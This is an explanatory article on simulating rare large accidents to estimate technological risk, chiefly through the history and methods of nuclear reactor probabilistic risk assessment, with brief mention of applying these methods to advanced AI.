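# Simulating Large Accidents to Assess the Risks of Technology, from Nuclear Power to Advanced AI

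## What it means to simulate an accident that has not happened

Accident simulation means working out how an accident that has not yet happened could occur, how likely it is, and how much harm it would do. Its basic unit is the accident scenario, a chain of events that leads from a first failure to a specified harm. Engineers use the method when a technology could cause losses so large that society cannot wait to learn from experience how often they occur. It matured in nuclear power, where regulators use the results to help decide what safety equipment a plant needs and which changes its owner may make. Other hazardous industries have their own versions, and researchers are now trying to apply it to advanced AI.

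### Why past losses are not enough

Common accidents don't need to be simulated. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses car accidents as the easy case. Americans had about 15 million of them in 1971, and roughly one in 300 was fatal, which makes about 50,000 deaths a year, or 2.5 for every 10,000 people. The rate changes little from year to year, so one year's count predicts the next year's fairly well.

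About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States when the study's team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did its work. Plants of this type had run for a total of about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without melting any fuel, and only melting fuel could release radioactivity on a large scale. With no such accidents to count, the team had to estimate the risk rather than measure it.

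Zero melts in 200 reactor-years is weak evidence about how often cores melt. If cores melt at an average rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of no melts in 200 reactor-years is e^(−200λ). That chance is 37 percent at a rate of 1 in 200, 90 percent at 1 in 2,000, and 99 percent at 1 in 20,000, the rate Rasmussen's team estimated. A clean record would not be very surprising at any of these rates, but in a country with 100 reactors, they would mean a melted core every two years, every 20 years or every 200 years on average.

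Even thousands of reactor-years of operation leave the accident rate uncertain. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 3 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years from the American record of one core-damage accident (Three Mile Island, in 1979) in about 3,840 reactor-years. The 90 percent range is 0.1 to 8, a factor of 80. The estimate also depends on which reactors one includes and how one counts accidents. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, several authors used the world's record to estimate rates, which ranged from 1 to 20 per 10,000 reactor-years. The highest came from counting only boiling-water reactors with certain containment types, and from treating Fukushima's three damaged reactors as three independent accidents.

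All these estimates treat reactors as interchangeable across designs, sites and decades, although reactors differ and owners have rebuilt and re-equipped many of them in response to earlier accidents. Siu and colleagues are NRC staff defending their agency's own method, but they concede that a large gap between the counted rate and the modelled one should prompt modellers to re-examine their assumptions. Even a crude count provides a check that does not depend on which accidents a modeller thought of.

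Analysts can estimate the chance of a rare event without direct data by breaking it into more common events. Nobody has seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but the chance is one half to the fiftieth power, or about one in 10^15. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough for analysts to measure their failure rates and use them to calculate the chance of a melted core in much the same way. When an event can't be broken down like this, analysts sometimes extrapolate. Records of a river rising 35 feet give some idea of how often it will rise 40 feet, but much less idea of how often it will rise 50.

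The coin calculation works because one toss has no effect on the next, but pieces of equipment can fail from the same cause. A flood that disables one generator, for example, will probably disable the one beside it. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it is the main reason simply multiplying failure probabilities can make a plant look far safer than it is.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

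The standard definition of risk in this field comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, in their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario *s*, with a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

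R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Take an imaginary plant that stores chlorine, with invented figures.

| What can happen | Chance per year | Deaths | Chance × deaths | Chance per year of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valve leaks and workers close it within minutes | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10101 |
| A pipe breaks and gas reaches the nearest street | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.00101 |
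| A tank bursts while the wind blows toward the town | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.00001 |

The first three columns are the triplets. The fourth column adds up to the expected loss, 0.2 deaths a year. No actual year looks like that average, because nobody dies in about nine years out of ten, and 5,000 people die in one possible year.

The last column adds up the chances from the bottom row upward, so each entry is the chance of at least that many deaths. It shows how the risk is divided between small and large accidents, which the expected loss does not. Plotted against the number of deaths, the column forms a descending staircase, which analysts smooth into a frequency-consequence curve. Both axes are usually logarithmic because the numbers span many powers of ten. The curve's height at the left end is the chance of any harm at all, and the point where it drops away on the right is the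 largest harm on the list.

Two technologies can have the same expected loss and very different curves. The NRC's study compares an accident that happens once a year and kills one person with an accident that happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000. Each kills one person a year on average. The first curve is high and stops at one death, while the second is ten thousand times lower and extends to 10,000 deaths. Over fifty years, the first technology kills about fifty people. The second has a 99.5 percent chance of killing nobody, but if an accident does happen, it kills 10,000.

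People generally tolerate one large accident less than many small ones that kill as many people in total. Rasmussen's team suspected that the public ignores the low probability of a large accident and treats whatever is possible as likely. That may be part of the explanation, but people also have sound reasons, since one accident with 10,000 dead overwhelms hospitals and destroys communities, while 10,000 scattered deaths do not.

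This is why Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability *times* consequence, and prefer to say probability *and* consequence. When two curves cross, neither risk is bigger overall. Ranking them requires a value judgment about how much worse a large accident is than many small ones, and the multiplication hides that judgment. People still use the formula, even in some NRC documents. Siu and colleagues say this is because a single number is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal.

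A chance of "1 in 100,000 per year" needs some interpretation when the plant will stand for only forty years. Kaplan and Garrick define *frequency* as the countable result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, and *probability* as a degree of belief, which they calibrate with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. On this reading, a risk estimate describes present knowledge. It is not a forecast, just as knowing that seven is the most likely total of two dice does not mean predicting that the next throw will be a seven.

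Critics of the Reactor Safety Study objected to defining risk as a list of possible accidents, because the possibilities are endless, any actual list is finite, and the missing accidents are the worrying ones. Kaplan and Garrick answer that the list for every alternative to nuclear power is also incomplete. That is true, but the lists for older technologies are less incomplete, because their unexpected accidents have had more time to happen. Kaplan and Garrick also propose adding a row for "other" accidents, with a probability estimated from the fact that none has happened yet. This gives people a specific number to debate, but the number is based on the same short, accident-free record as before, and 200 reactor-years without an accident are as weak evidence about unlisted accidents as about listed ones.

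### Four activities called simulation

In accident analysis, "simulation" can mean a logic model, a physical model, an exercise or a story, and these contribute different parts of the triplet.

Event trees and fault trees are logic models, which contain no physics. An event tree starts from an initiating event, the first departure from normal operation, and branches at each barrier according to whether the barrier works or fails. A barrier is anything meant to stop the scenario, whether a device, a procedure or a person. A fault tree works backward from a failed barrier to the combinations of smaller failures that could have caused it. Three barriers give up to eight paths through an event tree, and Rasmussen's team defined thousands. The trees yield the scenarios and, when every branch has a failure probability, their likelihoods.

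Physical models calculate temperatures, pressures, the melting of fuel and the drift of a radioactive cloud. The logic model depends on these calculations to establish whether one working pump out of two is enough and how many minutes the operators have to act. Physical models also predict an accident's consequences. To estimate harm to health, the NRC's study covered 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. Researchers have long wanted to merge logic and physics into one model that simulates the plant and its crew over time, an approach they call dynamic PRA. According to Siu and colleagues, no such model had affected a regulatory decision as of 2016, partly because of the amount of computing required.

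In an exercise, real people respond to an invented accident. A crew in a replica control room might deal with a simulated pipe break, or officials around a table might work through an evacuation. Organisers can learn how long a diagnosis takes or which instruction people misread. Exercises are a poor way to estimate probabilities, because organisers can run only a few of them and the participants know that nobody is in danger.

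A narrative scenario is a written account of how events might unfold. It takes little effort to write and can include possibilities that no diagram yet contains. But added detail makes a story more convincing even though it can only make the story less probable. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), who want to apply these methods to AI, therefore insist on combining scenarios with numerical estimates. They use scenarios to cover what the numbers leave out, and estimates because trade-offs can't be settled without them.

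### Pass-or-fail tests and probabilistic assessment

Regulators use simulated accidents in two ways. The first, deterministic safety analysis, is used to check whether a design can survive a fixed set of accidents. The analyst makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that the largest pipe breaks clean through while a safety pump is out of service, and calculates whether temperatures and pressures stay within their limits. The plant passes or fails, and nobody has to estimate how likely the accident is. The accidents that a plant must by rule withstand in this way are called design-basis accidents.

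Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) fills in the whole list of triplets. It also covers accidents outside the fixed set, including those in which several barriers fail together, and compares them with each other. The Reactor Safety Study, an early PRA, indicated that small pipe breaks could contribute more to the total risk than large ones, even though a plant that could cope with the largest break had seemed safe against smaller ones.

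A worst-case calculation can be useful even without likelihoods. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated an upper limit for the harm from a reactor accident, because Congress was considering government indemnity and needed to know how large the bill could be. The odds made little difference for that purpose, but they are very important when choosing between a better pump and a higher flood wall.

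Pessimistic assumptions give a deterministic test its margin, but they distort the ranking of risks in a PRA. If the analyst overstates the risk from fires tenfold and leaves the estimate for floods alone, money goes to the wrong problem. Siu and colleagues therefore want analysts to give realistic estimates, state the uncertainty, and leave caution to the decision-maker. The NRC uses PRA alongside deterministic rules and does not base decisions on it alone. Combining the two is normal elsewhere too. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations and found both approaches in every one.

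### From a lost pump to harm off the site

A water-cooled reactor can melt after its operators have shut it down. The core holds about 100 tons of uranium in thin metal rods, with water flowing around them. Shutdown stops the splitting of uranium atoms almost at once, but the fragments of atoms already split are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at a few percent of full power and then falls slowly. In a plant that supplies a city of half a million people, 2 percent is about 60 megawatts, which the cooling systems must remove. Cooling can fail because a pipe breaks. The water, which is at 50 to 100 times the pressure in a car tyre, then flashes to steam and blows out of the hole, and emergency pumps must replace it. Cooling can also fail with every pipe intact. For example, the plant may lose its power supply and then all the systems that remove decay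 heat, so that the water boils away. The uncovered fuel heats up and melts at around 5,000°F (2,800°C). The last barrier is the containment, a nearly leak-tight building with sprays, pools or filters that trap radioactive particles. It may hold for some time. Rasmussen's team expected that the molten mass would eventually melt through the concrete floor, in which case the soil would trap most of the material. Less probably, rising pressure would burst the building and send a much larger release into the air.

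The NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* describes how a nuclear PRA follows this path in three stages, each using the results of the one before. Level 1 runs from the initiating event to core damage. Its main result is the core damage frequency, which is the sum of the frequencies of all the scenarios that end in core damage. Core damage comes before melting, by about 40 minutes at Three Mile Island. Level 2 follows the accident through the reactor vessel and the containment to produce the source term, which is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material that escapes. Level 3 adds weather, population and evacuation to estimate early deaths, later cancers and economic costs.

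The frequency estimated at one level can be a very poor guide to the frequency at the next. The NRC's 1975 study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths at 1 in 3 million, and the chance of one with a thousand or more at 1 in 100 million. On those figures, only about one melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon after the accident. Most American PRA work nevertheless concentrates on Level 1, so regulators and owners usually discuss the frequency of reactor damage rather than of harm to the public.

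A recent NRC project covers all three levels for a site with two nearly identical reactors, as they stood in 2012. In *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*, Cooper and Kuritzky (2026) report the Level 1 results. They put core damage at about once in 8,000 years of operation for a single reactor and once in 77,000 years for both. If the two reactors failed independently, multiplying their probabilities would put the chance of damage to both in the same year at about 1 in 64 million. The project's figure is about 800 times higher. Earthquakes, which shake both reactors at once, account for more than half of the project's figure. The analysts assumed that an earthquake strong enough to disable a component in one reactor would also disable its twin in the other, but they judged that this pessimistic assumption made little difference to the result.

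## Choosing which accidents to simulate

An accident simulation covers only the scenarios its users choose, so it gives no probability or death toll for an accident they leave out. Ignoring a working barrier can also make a minor accident appear catastrophic in the results. Engineers have chosen scenarios in several ways. The earliest large study of reactor accidents used the worst accident thought possible.

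### The worst case

Congress's debate over government insurance for nuclear plants led the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to produce *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), usually called WASH-740 after its document number. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did the work for the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power at the time.

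WASH-740 modeled a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, or 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, about 30 miles from a major city. The reactor had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of radioactive material. The study assumed the size of each release without working out which broken pipe or failed pump would cause it. In the mildest case, all the radioactive material escaped from the core but the containment held. In the middle case, all the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine got out, along with 1 percent of the strontium. In the worst case, half of all the radioactive material in the core went into the air.

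With the containment intact, the public's losses would probably be limited to the cost of evacuation and of land out of use. The middle case killed between 2 and 900 people. The worst case killed up to 3,400, injured up to 43,000 and did up to $7 billion of damage. People remember these figures, but the low end of the same case was no deaths, no injuries and $500,000 of damage. The whole range came from varying the weather (day or night, dry or rainy) and the size of the particles. The scientists chose pessimistic values where they were unsure, but warned that some weather, combined with other bad luck, could do even more harm than the high estimate.

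The Brookhaven scientists couldn't calculate how likely the accidents they studied were. Some of the experts they asked refused to give a number. The rest estimated the probability of a major release outside the containment at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year, but the scientists warned that no facts supported these figures.

Congress asked for an update in 1964, according to *Containing the Atom*, an official history (Walker, 1992). Brookhaven again looked for the worst accident, which the project's director defined as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false". This time it assumed that the core of a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity melted, the safety systems failed and a large hole opened in the containment. The estimates rose to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, and the radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.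 The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* adds a figure of 100,000 injuries. Reactors had gained new safety equipment since 1957, but it made no difference under Brookhaven's rules because nobody could prove it would work.

These figures put the AEC in an awkward position. If the containment held, there would be so little harm outside the plant that the industry would hardly need government insurance, which the AEC wanted to extend. If it failed, the results would help opponents of nuclear power. One official suggested studying "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards". The AEC published no report and instead told Congress in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than the 1957 estimate. By Walker's account, a contractor also examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation, but could say with 95 percent confidence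 only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

When every barrier fails by assumption, a better pump doesn't change the answer, so a worst case is little help in designing a plant.

### Design-basis accidents

Designers use design-basis accidents, scenarios that distinguish a good plant from a bad one by whether it would survive them. Engineers group initiating events by their effect on the plant, such as loss of coolant or power. They exclude events they consider too unlikely to be credible, then keep the event from each group that strains a given barrier most. Equipment that can handle that event should also handle the milder ones in its group.

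The standard example is a clean break of the largest coolant pipe. In the traditional American calculation, the analyst assumes that the reactor is running at 102 percent of its licensed power when the pipe breaks, and that the decay heat is 20 percent above its standard value. The analyst then applies the single-failure rule, which means assuming that one safety component also fails, and choosing the one whose loss would make the accident worst. Suppose the plant has lost its outside power supply and has two emergency pumps, each with its own diesel generator. The worst single failure is probably a diesel that does not start, because its pump then has no power and the other must refill the core alone. One American rule limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). If the calculated temperature goes above that limit, the design fails, however unlikely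 the accident is.

To meet the rule, a plant needs at least two pumps, and they cannot both depend on the same diesel generator. But the rule does not require designers to consider a flood that stops both generators. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces how the AEC extended the rule. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design criteria applied it to the systems that shut the reactor down, and by 1967 it also covered electric power and the cooling of the core and the containment.

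Tests of different barriers can start from incompatible assumptions. The pipe-break test requires the fuel to stay largely intact. But according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants*, each plant's safety analysis also includes a hypothetical accident in which all the radioactive noble gases in the fuel, such as xenon and krypton, escape into the containment. This would happen only if the fuel were very badly damaged. Analysts assume it anyway, so that even a plant with good pumps must have a strong containment.

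The weak point of the method is deciding which accidents are "credible". The AEC's 1965 draft required the containment to stay intact even if emergency cooling failed completely. In 1966 reviewers realised that the molten core of one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment. The 1967 draft dropped the requirement to withstand complete cooling failure. It required only a "substantial margin" and relied more on cooling systems with plenty of backup.

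Wellock also describes a dispute over whether a reactor might fail to shut down after a routine disturbance, such as a loss of the water supply to its steam generators. Such disturbances happened about once a year at a typical plant. The AEC's staff estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed. General Electric, which sold reactors, said that the accident was not credible and put its probability at less than 1 in 400 trillion. People who disagree this much about a probability can't agree on which accidents are credible, and leaving the number unstated only hides their disagreement.

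The British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer found the selection arbitrary and proposed in 1967 that regulators consider a spectrum of accidents and their probabilities. General Electric, which also wanted looser rules for containments, argued that the AEC's list missed small mishaps that could become serious. Small pipe breaks show that this argument had merit. A large break lets the pressure fall quickly, so low-pressure pumps can push water in. After a small break, the pressure can stay too high for those pumps, and the crew may take longer to work out what is wrong.

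### The reasonable worst case

Governments planning for emergencies often use a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of an event that planners consider plausible after excluding very unlikely variations. The UK's National Risk Register uses these scenarios to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. Touzet and colleagues call the register's method semi-quantitative because it sorts likelihood and impact into numbered bands.

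The register's nuclear entry, the Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident*, describes an accident at a British site that releases radioactive material beyond the site boundary. No immediate deaths are expected off the site, but radiation could harm some people there and cause cancers later. The impact score is 5 ("catastrophic"), the highest available. The entry calls the scenario "extremely unlikely", which fits the lowest of the five likelihood bands, below 0.2 percent.

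The Cabinet Office says this scenario is harsher than usual because British law requires planning for nuclear accidents "far beyond a reasonable worst-case". Using a harsh scenario is sensible for deciding how many iodine tablets to store, but it makes nuclear accidents harder to compare with other threats. A milder nuclear accident would have a lower impact and a higher likelihood, so the choice of scenario may explain part of the difference between a nuclear accident and a flood on the register's chart. The lowest likelihood band also has no lower limit, so a chance of 1 in 10 million gets the same score as a chance of 1 in 1,000.

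### Searching for scenarios

Worst cases and design-basis accidents start from an accident that somebody already has in mind. Engineers also have methods for finding accidents they haven't thought of. A household water heater, which Bell Labs used in 1963 to illustrate its new fault trees, can show how these methods differ. Suppose the heater has a tank, an electric heating element, a thermostat that switches the element on and off, and a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

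In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each part in turn and lists every way it can fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. If the thermostat sticks on, the water overheats and the relief valve opens. If the relief valve sticks shut, nothing happens as long as the thermostat works, so the owner won't notice, and somebody must therefore test the valve regularly. But the tank bursts only if both parts fail, and an analyst who takes one part at a time can easily miss that combination, which a fault tree starting from the burst tank would show.

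In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team examines what flows between the parts by combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. "No flow" into the tank might mean that the element is heating an empty tank after a repair. "Reverse flow" might mean that hot water runs back into the cold pipe when the pressure in the street drops. "More pressure" might lead someone to ask about a one-way valve that a plumber has added to the inlet, which leaves the water no room to expand as it heats. A team using FMEA would probably miss this valve because it is working as it should.

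System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every command, the analyst checks for four kinds of unsafe control action, then asks why a person or device might still give an unsafe command.

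| Unsafe control action | Example in the water heater |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that safety requires | The thermostat does not switch the element off, because its sensor sits beside the cold inlet |
| Someone or something gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | A controller heats the water far above normal to use up cheap electricity, and someone is scalded at the tap |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A plumber turns the power back on before the tank has refilled |
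| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | A timer ends the heating before the water is hot enough to kill bacteria |

None of these examples requires a broken part. The timer works as its designer intended, but the designer was thinking about electricity bills and overlooked bacteria. This kind of accident matters more as software makes more decisions, because software can follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

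The methods overlap in practice. For example, a HAZOP team might find the bacteria by asking about "less temperature". All the methods also depend on what the team knows. The guide words and the four kinds of unsafe action prompt good questions, but a team that has never heard of bacteria in lukewarm water tanks may still miss them. None of the methods includes a way to judge when the team has found enough possible accidents.

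### Whether the list can be complete

A nuclear plant has far more possible accidents than anyone can examine. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, estimated that there are perhaps billions of paths through a reactor's logic. Their review of Rasmussen's 1975 study, which also found the study's error ranges too narrow, describes event trees, fault trees and FMEA as different ways of selecting a manageable set of these paths. They saw no point in arguing about which was best. That is fair for accidents in which each part either works or fails, but they admitted that leaking valves and fires of different sizes fit badly into such diagrams. The water heater's timer would also be missing from a diagram until somebody had thought about bacteria.

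Lewis and colleagues concluded that event trees and fault trees can never be mathematically complete. They cared more about whether analysts can show "with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are omitted". They counted an omitted contribution as significant if it would at least double the overall risk. Whether analysts can meet this standard depends on why a scenario is missing.

Some scenarios are missing because the analysts found them and judged them too unlikely to matter. A rough calculation can show whether they matter in total. Suppose a team drops 10,000 scenarios, each with a chance below 1 in 10 billion per year. Together they add at most 1 in a million per year, or 2 percent of the 1-in-20,000 chance of a core melt that Rasmussen's team estimated. If the team can say only that each is below 1 in 100 million, the total could be 1 in 10,000, twice the estimated risk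 from all the scenarios that were included. The individual estimates must also be right, and they can be far too low if they overlook common-cause failures. Lewis and colleagues had no reason to doubt that the scenarios Rasmussen's team had dropped were unimportant, but they had not checked the sum.

The reviewers were not convinced by the 1975 study's finding that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. Their doubt about earthquakes looks justified, given how much earthquakes matter in the NRC's recent study of a two-reactor site.

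Scenarios that nobody has thought of are the hardest to rule out. The only direct evidence about them is the accident-free record, which in 1978 covered about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors. At 95 percent confidence, unknown scenarios could still have caused up to 1 meltdown per 100 reactor-years, about 200 times Rasmussen's estimate. Showing with the same confidence that they did not raise the total rate above twice his estimate would take 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or three centuries for a country with 100 reactors.

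Some of the reviewers thought that near misses could fill this gap. They argued that if important scenarios were missing, the early stages of some should already have occurred, and none had, except possibly in a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They concluded that unknown scenarios might multiply the estimated risk by a small factor, but not by ten or more. Others in the group had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the risk from anything as complex as a nuclear plant was far below the limit set by experience. Wellock reports that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, had doubted before Rasmussen's study began that analysts could give adequate assurance that they had considered every kind of failure.

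The argument from near misses works only for scenarios that usually stop short of an accident. Suppose an unknown scenario melts a core once in 20,000 reactor-years. If it has to get past a last barrier that fails only once in 100 times, it will come close about once in 200 reactor-years, and 300 reactor-years of operation would probably have revealed it. But if the scenario begins with a rare flood that disables every barrier at once, there are no near misses, and the chance that such a flood would have occurred in 300 reactor-years is only about 1.5 percent. For events like this, a plant's own record is nearly useless, and analysts have to look for older evidence, such as traces of past floods and earthquakes in the ground.

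## Simulating the accident and the harm it does

Once analysts have chosen an accident scenario, they calculate how fast it would unfold and how much harm it would do. In the United States they usually use two computer programs. MELCOR simulates the accident inside the plant and calculates the source term. MACCS uses the source term to calculate where the radioactive material goes, who is exposed to it and how many people die. The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012) used both programs to study Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia, the two plants that Rasmussen's team had studied. One of its scenarios, a long loss of all power at Peach Bottom, shows how the calculation works.

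### Inside the plant

Peach Bottom has two boiling-water reactors, in which water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam drives the turbine. In the scenario, an earthquake stronger than the designers allowed for cuts the plant off from the grid and disables its emergency diesel generators and a backup line from a nearby dam. The NRC estimated that such a blackout would damage a core about 3 times per million reactor-years. The reactor shuts down, but decay heat keeps boiling the water away. One pump runs on steam from the reactor and can still replace the water, but its controls depend on batteries.

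The NRC's *Modeling Potential Reactor Accident Consequences*, a plain-language account of the study, gives this timetable for an accident in which the operators' emergency measures fail.

| Hours after the blackout | In the plant | Outside the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | Staff declare a general emergency | |
| 1:30 | | Sirens sound for the general emergency |
| 4 | The batteries run out | |
| 5 | The flow of water to the reactor stops | |
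| 7 | | Everyone within 10 miles has left, except those who refuse |
| 13 | The bottom of the reactor vessel is dry | |
| 20 | Molten fuel breaks through the vessel and the containment | The release begins |

MELCOR divides the plant into connected compartments and calculates, in small time steps, how water, steam, gases and heat move between them. The analysts supply the plant's layout, the decay heat and radioactive contents of the fuel, and a list of which equipment works. They also specify what the operators do and when, based largely on tabletop exercises with the plant's senior operators.

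As the water level drops, the uncovered fuel heats up and its zirconium tubes react with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, as well as hydrogen, which can later explode in the building around the containment. The hot fuel also releases cesium, iodine and other radioactive materials. Relief valves let the steam carry these materials out of the vessel into a large pool of water, which traps much of them. Eventually the molten fuel falls to the bottom of the vessel, breaks through and spreads across the containment floor until it touches the steel wall and melts a hole in it. In this scenario, about 2 percent of the core's iodine and less than 1 percent of its cesium escape within 48 hours.

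That result depends heavily on how a relief valve fails. The valve opens and closes many times as the pressure rises and falls, and the analysts assumed that wear would soon make it stick open. In later runs that varied the inputs, the NRC found that the valve might instead last until heat disabled it, and that a main steam pipe might then rupture too. Steam from a broken pipe can reach the containment without passing through the pool, so more radioactive material can escape. These runs still supported SOARCA's main conclusions. In *Analysis of long-term station blackout at Peach Bottom using MELCOR*, an older simulation of the same blackout, the vessel failed while still at high pressure, which a stuck-open valve would have relieved.

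The NRC cites research that found it almost impossible for molten fuel to melt through the steel containment wall early in an accident if the containment floor is wet. A portable pump could therefore prevent this failure by wetting the floor, even after the core has melted. The analysts also stopped counting the release at 48 hours because they assumed that pumps and generators from elsewhere would be working by then. If an accident starts releasing material at hour 20, they count 28 hours of release.

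MELCOR calculates how much of each of nine chemical groups is released, sorted into ten particle sizes. The analysts divided most of the release into one-hour segments. MACCS needs the particle sizes because large particles fall to the ground sooner, and the hourly segments because the wind changes.

### From the release to a dose

The simplest plume calculation needs only one line. For a steady release at ground level, the concentration directly downwind, also at ground level, is

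χ / Q = 1 / (π × σy × σz × u)

Here χ is the concentration in the air, Q is the amount released per second, and u is the wind speed. The plume is densest in the middle and thins out along a bell curve, with sideways and vertical spreads σy and σz. A faster wind spreads each second's release over a greater length of air, and a wider or taller plume dilutes it further. The formula has π where a plume high in the air would have 2π, because the ground stops material from spreading downward, which doubles the concentration.

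Suppose the spreads are 80 metres and 30 metres, which is typical about a kilometre downwind in moderately turbulent air, and the wind blows at 3 metres per second. Then

χ / Q = 1 / (π × 80 × 30 × 3) ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ s/m³

At Peach Bottom's average wind speed in 2006, 2.1 metres per second, the result would be about 40 percent higher.

Suppose the plant releases 10¹⁵ becquerels of iodine-131, a few hundredths of a percent of what a large reactor holds, and someone stands outdoors in the middle of the plume the whole time. One becquerel is one atom decaying per second. The length of the release doesn't change how much the person inhales, because spreading the same amount over twice the time halves its concentration. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.183 uses a breathing rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ cubic metres per second, about 21 litres a minute, for the first hours of an accident. Federal Guidance Report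 No. 11, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives a dose of 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ sieverts for each becquerel of iodine-131 inhaled. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of harm to the body.

Dose = 10¹⁵ × 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ × 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 8.9 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 0.14 sieverts

This is about 22 times what an average American receives in a year from natural sources and medicine. The thyroid gland receives a much larger dose because iodine collects there. The same EPA report lists a thyroid dose of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ sieverts per becquerel, or about 4.5 sieverts in this example. Potassium iodide tablets reduce this dose by filling the thyroid with ordinary iodine first.

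The formula is easy to misuse. It applies only in the middle of the plume. One kilometre from the source, the concentration 240 metres to the side is about 1 percent as high, and a wind shift of 14 degrees would move the plume that far. In still air, the formula gives an infinite concentration because the wind speed is zero. It also leaves out hills, buildings, rain and the fact that a hot plume tends to rise over people nearby.

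MACCS corrects some of these faults. It calculates how far a hot plume rises and how much material rain and settling remove, and it sends each hour's release in its own direction. But each release still travels in a straight line, even if the wind later turns. For SOARCA, the analysts repeated the calculation for about 1,000 weather sequences from a year of hourly measurements at each plant. The straight-line assumption probably matters little for an average over that many sequences, but it would make MACCS a poor guide to which town to evacuate during an accident.

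The inhalation formula also leaves out the material that lands on the ground. A typical particle in SOARCA settles at about 4 millimetres per second. In the example above, this would leave nearly 200 million becquerels of iodine on every square metre. Half of the iodine-131 decays in eight days, so most of it is gone within a few months. Cesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so it is the bigger problem for people who want to return home.

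### Evacuation, return and cancer

Radiation can kill within weeks or months, but only after a large dose in a short time. People who leave before the plume arrives avoid such a dose, so the number of early deaths depends mainly on how many people evacuate in time.

The analysts had to specify how people would behave, because MACCS doesn't predict it. They divided the population into six groups, including schoolchildren, hospital patients and people who refuse to leave, and used local emergency plans to set a departure time and speed for each group that would evacuate. They assumed that 99.5 percent of people within 10 miles would leave and, based on a telephone survey, that 20 percent of those living 10 to 20 miles away would leave without an order. Leaving without an order may protect those people, but it can also delay people who live closer to the plant.

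In the long blackout, the evacuation ends 13 hours before the release begins, so even a badly delayed evacuation would probably succeed. In the study's short blackout, the batteries fail immediately and the release starts after about eight hours, only an hour after an evacuation on the same timetable would finish.

The analysts also simulated collapsed bridges, broken traffic signals and late warnings after the earthquake. These problems hardly changed the risk of cancer, because most of the radiation dose in SOARCA comes after people return home. In the Peach Bottom calculation, people return when their expected dose falls below a Pennsylvania limit of about 5 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year. They then receive small doses from cesium in the ground, and MACCS adds up their exposure over 50 years.

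The number of cancers therefore depends partly on a policy choice. A stricter limit would mean fewer cancers, but more people would lose their homes for longer. MACCS can calculate both effects. It uses costs to determine whether contaminated land would be cleaned, closed for a time or abandoned, and it can add up the resulting economic losses. The NRC's *MACCS Best Practices as Applied in the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses* (2014) lists decontamination and cost among the inputs that users must choose. But SOARCA reported only the risk of death, so readers can't tell how much land people would have to give up to keep its cancer figures low.

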